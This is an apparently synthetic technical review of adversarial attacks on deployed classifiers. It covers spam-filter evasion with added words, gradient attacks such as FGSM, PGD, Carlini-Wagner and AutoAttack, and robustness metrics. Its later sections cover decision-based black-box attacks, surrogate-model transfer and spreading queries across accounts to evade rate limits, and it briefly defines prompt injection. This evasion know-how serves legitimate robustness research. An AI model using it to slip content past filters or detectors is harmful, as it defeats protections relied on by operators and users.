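# Measuring the Practical Impact and Usability of Adversarial Attacks on Deployed Machine-Learning Models

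## What an adversarial attack on a deployed model is

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model give a wrong or harmful output, most often by altering its input. A model is deployed if people or other software already rely on its outputs, as when an email provider uses one to sort customers' mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the field's vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that "induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a model at deployment time. To be useful to an attacker, the altered input must also keep the meaning or function the attacker needs. For example, a spam email changed to get past a filter must still advertise something.

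Spam filtering is one of the oldest cases that researchers have studied, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

### How a small change flips a decision

A classic spam filter breaks an email into features, mostly the words that occur in it. During training, an algorithm goes through many emails that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate and gives each feature a numerical weight. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the early 2000s, the weight of a word is the logarithm of a ratio: how often the word occurs in spam, divided by how often it occurs in legitimate mail. The score of an email with features $X_1, \dots, X_n$ is

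$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

where the first term reflects how common spam is overall. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the email. The open-source filter SpamAssassin also works by addition. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, it sums the scores of all the rules that an email matches and by default declares the email spam at a total of 5.0 or more.

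Because the score is a sum, a spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words that lower the total. A word that appears in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail contributes log(1/4), or about −1.4, so adding three such words is enough to move a message from 4.0 above the threshold to below it.

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words this takes in practice. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also consists of weights and a threshold, but it is trained directly to tell spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through.

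Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because spam of the period was already full of random words. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, about 112 words got the median message past naive Bayes and about 149 got it past maximum entropy. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words. Maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was not safer in every respect. Its most negative weight was −0.63, so a single well-chosen word could lower a message's spam score by that amount. These figures come from filters that wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a rate Lowd and Meek attributed partly to labelling errors. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade.

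Academic work on evading spam filters began in 2004, according to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017). The subject drew far more attention after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could change an image classifier's answer by making changes to the image too small for a person to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. These images often fooled other networks too, including ones trained on different data. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method the same year.

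Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the score rises by 10.5. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.03. Nearly all of the rise therefore comes from choosing the direction of each shift, which is also why a spammer's random words fail where selected ones succeed. In one of their tests, a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose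 to 99% under such a change, although people can still read the altered digits.

Deep networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues could only argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on patterns that predict the label but do not match human perception. Theorists are still working on the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, concerns the type of network long standard in image recognition.

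### The model and the system around it

Lowd and Meek attacked a model, which consisted of a list of weights and a threshold. An email provider runs a larger machine-learning system, in which the trained model is one component alongside filters, rules, other models and the people who review doubtful cases. Microsoft, for example, describes the protection in Defender for Office 365 as four layers: edge protection, checks on the sender, content filtering and protection after delivery. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that some inputs to such systems never reach a model. In network intrusion detection, for instance, traffic that matches a known attack signature typically goes down a separate path without machine learning.

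An attack can therefore succeed at one level and fail at the other. It succeeds at the model level when the model gives a wrong output, and at the system level when the whole system fails in the way the attacker wanted. Thirty added words may push an email under the content threshold while the sender check still stops it. Conversely, spammers began around 2005 to put their message inside an attached picture, according to Biggio and Roli. A text classifier then had no sales pitch to score, so the spam could arrive without any error in the classifier's weights. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers added visual noise to defeat it.

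### Threat models and kinds of attack

Whether thirty words is realistic depends on who is attacking. A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

Biggio and Roli sort goals by the security property the attacker wants to violate. A spammer usually attacks integrity, getting an unwanted message through the filter while everything else works as before. An attack on availability would make the filter useless to its owners, for example by causing it to block so much ordinary mail that they switch it off. An attack on privacy extracts information about the system, its users or its data. Goals also vary in specificity, since an attacker may need a specific message to reach a specific person or may be content if any message reaches anyone.

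An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with white-box access knows all the parameters, while one with black-box access does not have them. In a spam filter, the parameters are the weights and the threshold, so a white-box attacker can look up the most useful words. Vassilev and colleagues also include the training data in white-box knowledge, and call the cases in between "gray-box". They justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst case, and regard black-box attacks as the most practical.

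These labels are coarse. Both of Lowd and Meek's attacks were black-box, but the spammer who could not test messages needed about four or five times as many words as the one who could. Biggio and Roli stress that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a spam filter, for example, knows that it looks at words. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found one whose "gray-box" attacker knew essentially what another paper's "white-box" attacker knew.

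Capabilities are the things an attacker can change or do. The NIST taxonomy includes control over the inputs to a finished model, control over training data, control over the model or its source code, and query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Different capabilities make different families of attack possible:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that its output is wrong.
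- In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for example by slipping malicious examples into the training data.
- Model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters.
- Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data.

The rest of this report is mainly about evasion. Language models are also vulnerable to a closely related attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

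### From a wrong output to harm

For an evasion attack to do harm through a deployed model, five conditions have to hold, in this order.

1. The attacker can reach the model. An email that the edge or sender layer stops never gets a content score, however well the spammer chose its words. An attack that relies on feedback also needs a route back. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes an attack that used a web bug, a remote image that reports when someone opens the email. Mail programs that do not load remote images cut off that feedback.

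2. The attacker can build a valid altered input. The spam must still be readable, and a malicious program must still run and do its damage. Biggio and Roli give an example from malware detection. An attacker can insert code that never executes, which leaves the program's behaviour intact and may mislead a detector that inspects the file. Against a detector that watches the program run, the same insertion achieves nothing.

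3. The model errs. This is the condition that most laboratory work measures, by methods and metrics that need separate treatment. It can fail even for a plausible attack: when Graham-Cumming added random words to a small spam message, the filter let through only 0.04% of the modified copies. It can also lapse with time. Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests suggested that frequent retraining blunts good-word attacks.

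4. The system acts on the error. A wrong score does harm only if something follows from it, such as delivery to an inbox. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) that passes its uncertain cases to human analysts. An attacker who merely lowers that model's confidence may have done no more than send the page to a person.

5. The result is worth the cost. Graham-Cumming's feedback attack did find a small set of words that worked, after 10,000 messages to a single user. A poisoning attack in the same article shows the problem more starkly. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam emails delivered, or nearly 3,400 for each one. Graham-Cumming judged both attacks impractical, although both worked.

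If any condition in this chain fails, the harm does not occur, and evidence about one condition reveals little about the others. This matters when reading the research, because only 20% of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real machine-learning systems. A high success rate against a model tested on its own is evidence for the third condition, but researchers often assume the first two.

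Practical impact is the harm a completed attack causes. Usability is how easily a given attacker can complete it, counting the access, skill, time and money required. An attack may be ruinous for the victim but possible for almost no one to carry out, while another may be easy but do so little harm that it is barely worth a defender's attention.

An attack's usability also depends on details of deployment that the model's accuracy does not measure, such as whether users share a filter. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users. On a service that works this way, a spammer with an ordinary account could test messages against the filter and then use the resulting words on every other customer. If each filter is trained on one person's mail, the spammer has to repeat the tests for each recipient. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering whom Graham-Cumming quotes, argued in 2002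 that the most innocent words are different for each recipient, such as the names of friends or terms from work, and that spammers have no way to find them. Graham-Cumming's later experiment showed that feedback can reveal some words that work, but the 10,000 messages produced a list for only one mailbox.

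## Measuring the effect on the model alone

The model's error is the easiest of the five conditions to test. A researcher needs a copy of the model and a set of labelled inputs, but no deployed product or real attacker. Most of the methods come from image classification, where an input is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, is easier to classify, while ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

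### How far an attack may go

Before running an attack, the tester usually sets a perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count an attack as successful if it finds a valid image that the model misclassifies and whose distance from the original is at most the budget, $\epsilon$. Researchers mainly use three distances:

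- The L0 distance is the number of values that differ.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest difference in any single value.

On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight of 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one value by 0.5 or every value by about 0.009. Changing every value by the full L∞ budget produces an image at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the original, more than three times the usual L2 budget. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance and budget were used.

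### The standard attacks

An image classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and chooses the class with the highest score. To train it, engineers minimise a loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. An attacker with white-box access can compute it. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the whole L∞ budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

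$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

This change does the most damage possible within the budget against a linear two-class model, such as the one that told 3s from 7s. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so one long step can go in a poor direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same aim, the highest loss within the budget, but takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

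$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ brings the image back into the permitted set. Under L∞, $P$ clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1. Under L2, each step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and $P$ shortens any change longer than $\epsilon$. Testers often start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the attack from several such points.

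Carlini and Wagner's attack, published in 2017, turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In its L2 version it searches for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where the scores are those of the altered image. The left-hand term measures the size of the change. The other term falls as the best wrong class catches up with the correct one, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two, and the attack tries several values of it. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$ and varies $w$ freely. Carlini and Wagner also published L0 and L∞ versions.

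All these attacks have settings that a tester can get wrong. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with settings fixed in advance. It works under L2 or L∞, and the model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with a step of twice the budget and, at fixed checkpoints, halve it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the objective or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, they resume from the best image so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn and maximises a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the scores). The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. The fourth, Square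 Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

### What to count

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when the tester attacks each one within the budget. Researchers calculate attack success rate in more than one way, so it is not always 100% minus robust accuracy.

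Suppose a model correctly classifies 920 of 1,000 images, and an attack then makes it misclassify 400 of those 920. The 80 images it originally misclassified remain misclassified.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |
| Robust accuracy | 520 / 1,000 | 52% |
| Attack success rate, correctly classified images only | 400 / 920 | 43.5% |
| Attack success rate, all images | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |

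Both success rates come from the same run. The 43.5% figure measures only what the attack achieved, while the 48% figure also includes 80 errors that the model made without it. A success rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. Readers who have it can convert between the two figures, since robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate on correctly classified images.

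In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and collection of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate an attack on 50 images. The model classified 46 correctly, and two of AutoAttack's four components changed its answer on 20 of those, leaving a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model scores 59.53% on the benchmark, which uses all four components. Fifty images are too few for a precise estimate, because chance alone typically moves such a figure by about seven percentage points.

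Measuring robust accuracy at a single budget also leaves out how the model does at other budgets. One can instead record, for each image $i$, the size $r_i$ of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, with $r_i = 0$ for images that it already gets wrong. The robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is then the share of images for which $r_i$ is greater than $\epsilon$. Plotting it for every budget gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Lowd and Meek's figure of 112 words is one point on such a curve, where the budget is the number of added words and half of the blocked spam gets past the filter.

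*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, includes a study that ran two attacks on 100 MNIST digits at increasing L2 budgets. The budgets below use the study's own pixel scale, and the figures are the percentages of digits that an undefended model misclassified.

| L2 budget | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 0 | 9 | 60 | 91 | 96 |
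| PGD | 0 | 45 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two attacks differ greatly only in the middle of the curve. A tester who looked only at 0.01 would conclude that the model resists both equally well, and at 1 the attacks again look almost equal.

### Why measured robustness is often too high

An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy against any particular attack is an upper limit on the true figure, and a poor attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof, which most models don't have. One of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Without such a proof, a model's measured robustness could be far too high.

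The simplest cause is a weak attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a network defended by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) kept an accuracy of 60.12% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but only 48.18% under AutoAttack.

Taking too few steps has a similar effect, because PGD cannot move a value further than the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Adding steps does not reliably fix this. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so an attack run for 1,000 steps is not necessarily strong.

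A harder problem arises when a defence hides the gradient. For the cross-entropy, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0. Both parts of the gradient then shrink towards zero, and the computer may round them to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though an adversarial example may be very near. Anyone can produce this effect by multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant. This makes the model far more confident but doesn't change its decisions, so the model is no more robust.

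Croce and Hein found a published defence with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and the version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy lowered it only to 79.67%. The full ensemble lowered it to 40.22%. To get round the problem, they designed the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

$$-\,\frac{\text{correct class's score}-\text{best score of any other class}}{\text{highest score}-\text{third-highest score}}$$

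Multiplying every score by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Another defence had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Its accuracy under attack was 89.48% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% when it used the other loss.

If an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than attacks that do, the defence is probably masking its gradients. One defence in the same tests had a clean accuracy of 79.28%, which FAB, a gradient-based attack, did not lower. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. The ensemble lowered it to 18.50%, further than any single attack, because different attacks succeeded on different images. The defence's original paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

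The accuracy curve is another way to check whether the attack works properly. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. If a model still appears to classify attacked images better than chance at that budget, the attack is not working properly.

### How adaptive attacks overturned published defences

Many defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before classification. Tiny changes to a pixel usually don't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD fails. An adaptive attacker can apply the rounding when computing the model's output, but treat it as leaving pixels unchanged when computing the gradient. Rounding alters the image only slightly, so the resulting gradient is accurate enough to be useful.

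Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They averaged the gradient over many random draws to attack defences that change the input at random. They examined nine defences from that year's edition of a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

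Researchers responded by trying to attack their own defences more seriously, with mixed results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences whose authors had attempted adaptive evaluations, and circumvented them all. By then Carlini and colleagues had also published a checklist for evaluations. It includes using adaptive attacks, trying different kinds of attack and verifying that each attack has converged, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Croce and Hein noticed that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness, which they attributed to the amount of tuning every new defence required.

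To see how much difference a fixed test would make, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its published figure came from a much more computationally intensive version of PGD with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine configurations of randomised defences, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. All nine scored below their published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

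AutoAttack runs in nearly the same way against every model, so it is not an adaptive attack. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is strong evidence that a defence has failed. Even if accuracy stays high, an attack designed for that defence might lower it.

### The RobustBench results

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. So that one test works for every entry, the benchmark's maintainers accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and do not run an optimisation for each input. They say defences outside these limits often just obstruct gradient attacks. They also invite adaptive attacks on the listed models so that they can report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each.

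| Images | Budget | Undefended model: clean / robust accuracy | Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 94.78% / 0.00% | 93.68% / 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 94.78% / 0.00% | 95.54% / 84.97% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 76.52% / 0.00% | 78.62% / 59.68% |

The zeros mean that with white-box access and no defence to overcome, AutoAttack fooled the model on every image the model had classified correctly. Defences have improved on this measure, from 59.53% for the 2019 model in the demonstration to 73.71% for the 2024 model that leads on CIFAR-10 under L∞. AutoAttack still fools the leading model on about 21% of the images that the model first classifies correctly.

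*VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, counted 98 robust models on the L∞ list for CIFAR-10, all published between 2018 and 2024. The table gives only a rough idea of this loss because the models in each row differ in size and design. *VanillaBench* instead looks up the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture as each robust one.

### Two evaluations from 2025

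A good benchmark does not prevent the older problems from recurring. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025, *PeerJ Computer Science*) compared four attacks on five undefended networks. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the nearest boundary between classes as flat and moves the image just across it. The networks ranged from a small fully connected one to VGG11, a deeper convolutional network. The study tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and averaged five runs for each pairing of network and attack.

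The table gives their results for two of the attacks. In each cell the figures are for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, in that order.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Rise in error rate under FGSM (points) | Rise in error rate under Carlini-Wagner (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 / 87 / 39 | 68 / 54 / 24 | 11 / 32 / 12 |
| LeNet | 91 / 82 / 48 | 11 / 43 / 29 | 6 / 28 / 18 |
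| Simple convolutional | 96 / 89 / 61 | 84 / 64 / 43 | 86 / 78 / 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 / 84 / 18 | 8 / 65 / 3 | 17 / 75 / 5 |
| VGG11 | 96 / 87 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 31 | 2 / 13 / 15 |

Zarras and colleagues concluded that an attack's effect depends heavily on the network's architecture. DeepFool did the most consistent damage but made more visible changes, and Carlini-Wagner was the least consistent. They explained VGG11's resistance to FGSM by its depth and MobileNetV2's by its design features.

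The attack settings may also explain many of these differences. FGSM had an L∞ budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget if pixels run from 0 to 1. PGD had a budget of 0.1 but took 40 steps of 0.001, so its steps could move a pixel by at most 0.04, less than half of its own budget and a fifth of FGSM's. This may be why PGD did less damage than FGSM to the fully connected network, although PGD is normally the stronger attack when the budgets are equal and the steps are sensible.

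The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so with enough iterations it should fool an undefended network on almost every image. Zarras and colleagues ran it for only ten iterations, which is the most likely reason it raised VGG11's error rate on MNIST by only 2 points. They acknowledge that they did not tune the settings for each network and that this may have weakened some attacks.

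MobileNetV2's result on CIFAR-10 also shows why clean accuracy matters. FGSM lowered its accuracy from 18% to 15%, and the simple convolutional network's from 61% to 18%. The size of the drop alone makes MobileNetV2 look much more robust, even though guessing among ten classes would give 10% and the simple network was still slightly more accurate under attack. On 1,000 images, MobileNetV2 would make 820 errors before the attack and 850 after it. The attack's success rate is therefore 85% if all images count, and about 17% if only the 180 that the model first classified correctly count.

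The study is good evidence that four particular attack configurations affect five networks differently, but it does not establish which attack is strongest or which architecture is safest. Its six metrics, including precision, recall and mean confidence, all describe the model's predictions. None measures how large a change the attack had to make, which DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are designed to minimise.

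The abstract of Meyers's thesis calls common robustness metrics "poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance". The claim rests on a study by Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth. They tested eight attacks on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a simpler one trained on MNIST, with and without defences such as adding noise to the training images or rounding the model's outputs. They varied the settings of both attacks and defences, limited the attacks to ten iterations and used 100 images for each.

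No defence helped against every attack, and some helped against one attack while making another more effective. Changing an attack's settings could drastically alter its success rate. These results give good reason to distrust a score from one attack at one setting. The study involved no deployed system and no real attacker, so it cannot show how well a laboratory score predicts what happens to a product in use.

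Meyers and colleagues propose instead measuring failures per second, which is the number of misclassified images divided by the time the computer takes to attack them. They compare this rate with the failure rates that industrial safety standards allow, and find every model far too unreliable. Attack time is worth measuring because it affects how much an attack costs. But the rate is an odd measure of safety, since a faster computer makes the same model look less safe, as Meyers and colleagues point out. A defence can also improve its score just by slowing the computation, and they attribute most of the improvements they saw to changes in time rather than accuracy.

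Another problem with the comparison to safety standards is that the standards count failures while a machine is operating, whereas this rate counts failures per second of an attacker's computing time. The two would match only if a camera encountered adversarial images as fast as a computer could make them. Dust, lens flare or a faulty sensor could produce such images by accident, as Meyers and colleagues argue, but accidental changes are rarely close to the worst case. In the previous section's linear example, random shifts mostly cancelled out and barely moved the score.

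### Do small budgets describe real attackers?

The main argument for testing the worst case is that defenders rarely know who will attack them. If no change to an input within a given budget can fool a model, then no attacker can do so within that budget, even one who knows all the model's parameters. Testing against one assumed attacker doesn't show that the model would withstand a more skilled one.

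In practice the assurance is weaker, because AutoAttack cannot prove that it has found the worst case. More importantly, even a perfect test covers only attackers who stay within the budget. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that papers on small perturbations often cite security as their motive but seldom identify an attacker who would have to keep the change so small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, could knock the sign over. An attacker may also be free to choose the input from scratch, with no original image to stay close to.

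Robustness to small changes does not reliably carry over to other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues report that, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three models built to withstand small L∞ changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for these models, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across the types of corruption in the same collection.

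These budgets are appealing partly because they are mathematically convenient. Croce and Hein mention that for L2 and L∞, an exact formula brings an image back within the budget, which makes PGD simple to run. The maintainers of RobustBench give six applications as reasons this kind of robustness is still interesting, and only one is security. The others include interpretability and transfer learning.

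Gilmer and colleagues' objection is therefore strong against using a small-budget score to measure security, but weaker against using it to compare defences. The thousands of papers on the subject needed a common test, and a defence that fails against tiny changes can hardly be expected to protect against an attacker who may make larger ones. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about security than failing it, unless the budget reflects what attackers have to preserve. For Lowd and Meek's spammer, the natural budget was the number of words added, and those words could be visible as long as the sales pitch stayed readable.

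## The access, queries and effort an attack needs

Most standard attacks use the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with the model's parameters. Outsiders attacking a deployed model rarely have them. Some can submit inputs and see the outputs, but each query takes time and may cost money or lead to a ban.

### Attacking without the parameters

Some systems return scores with each answer, such as the probability of every class. An attacker can use them to calculate the loss $L$ for any image, and can then estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time:

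$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number, and $e_i$ indicates that only value $i$ changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient this way takes 3,073 queries, and a 40-step PGD attack takes about 123,000. An attacker can save queries by changing all the values at once in random directions and averaging the results, but the estimate is rougher. Square Attack, the black-box component of AutoAttack, uses the scores only to check whether its random changes to square patches of the image help.

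Other systems return only a decision. Lowd and Meek's spammer, for example, could see whether the filter blocked a test message but not how close the message came to the threshold. Attacks of this kind search for the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe the pattern that most of them follow:

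1. Choose a direction in which to change the original image, and go far enough for the model's answer to change.
2. Search between that point and the original for the place where the answer flips. Halving the interval each time, ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. Adjust the direction slightly, and keep the new one if the boundary is closer that way.
4. Repeat until the change is small enough.

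The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next direction. RayS reverses the change in a rectangular block of pixels. It spends one query checking whether the new direction produces an error at the current distance, and measures the new distance only if it does. HopSkipJump starts from a point on the boundary and tries $n$ small random moves $r_1,\dots,r_n$, with one query for each. It sets $z_i$ to 1 if move $i$ produces an error and to −1 if not, then computes

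$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, r_i$$

This average points roughly towards the region where the model errs, so the attack can use it in place of the gradient. An older attack, OPT, measures the distance to the boundary along each random direction. That gives a more precise estimate, but each measurement takes a search of many queries instead of just one.

In a transfer attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples on a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker controls. The attacker trains the surrogate on similar data or on the target's outputs, attacks it with a white-box method such as PGD, and submits the resulting examples to the target. This can succeed because adversarial examples for one network often fool others, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

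*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes two demonstrations by security researchers. A team at Silent Break Security discovered that Proofpoint, an email security company, was adding its model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. The team sent many emails, collected enough outputs to train a surrogate model, and used the surrogate to design emails that would evade the real detector. Researchers at Kaspersky attacked their own company's malware detector in a similar way, using only its yes-or-no verdicts. Others have tried transfer attacks on targets including Gmail's file classifier and commercial cars.

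Training a surrogate may take many queries, but these can be harmless, and the finished attack may need only one submission. However, the attacker cannot know beforehand whether an example that fools the surrogate will also fool the target.

### Query counts and rate limits

The first decision-based attack, Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later work cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues measured several attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. In the table, a flagged query is one that the model still assigns to the class the attacker wants to escape. The last column shows how long each attack would take if the operator allowed 100 queries a day.

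| Attack | Budget | Median queries | Flagged queries | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | L∞, 8/255 | 328 | 244 | 4 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 | 36 |
| HopSkipJump | L2, 10 | 1,752 | 953 | 18 |
| Sign-OPT | L2, 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 29 |
| Boundary Attack | L2, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 46 |
| OPT | L2, 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 98 |

These query counts are for a single image, and the attacker has to start again for the next one. A limit of 100 queries a day would hardly hinder someone who has one image to publish and can wait four days, but it could make the attack pointless for a spammer who needs thousands of different images. An attacker can also divide the queries among several accounts, so a limit is only as strong as the operator's control over who can open an account.

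### The cost of a flagged query

Researchers usually compare black-box attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this misses the main expense. A social network will accept thousands of holiday photos from one user but may suspend an account that uploads a few forbidden ones. They therefore propose this measure:

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

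where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the system flags. In their tests, at least half of every attack's queries were flagged ones.

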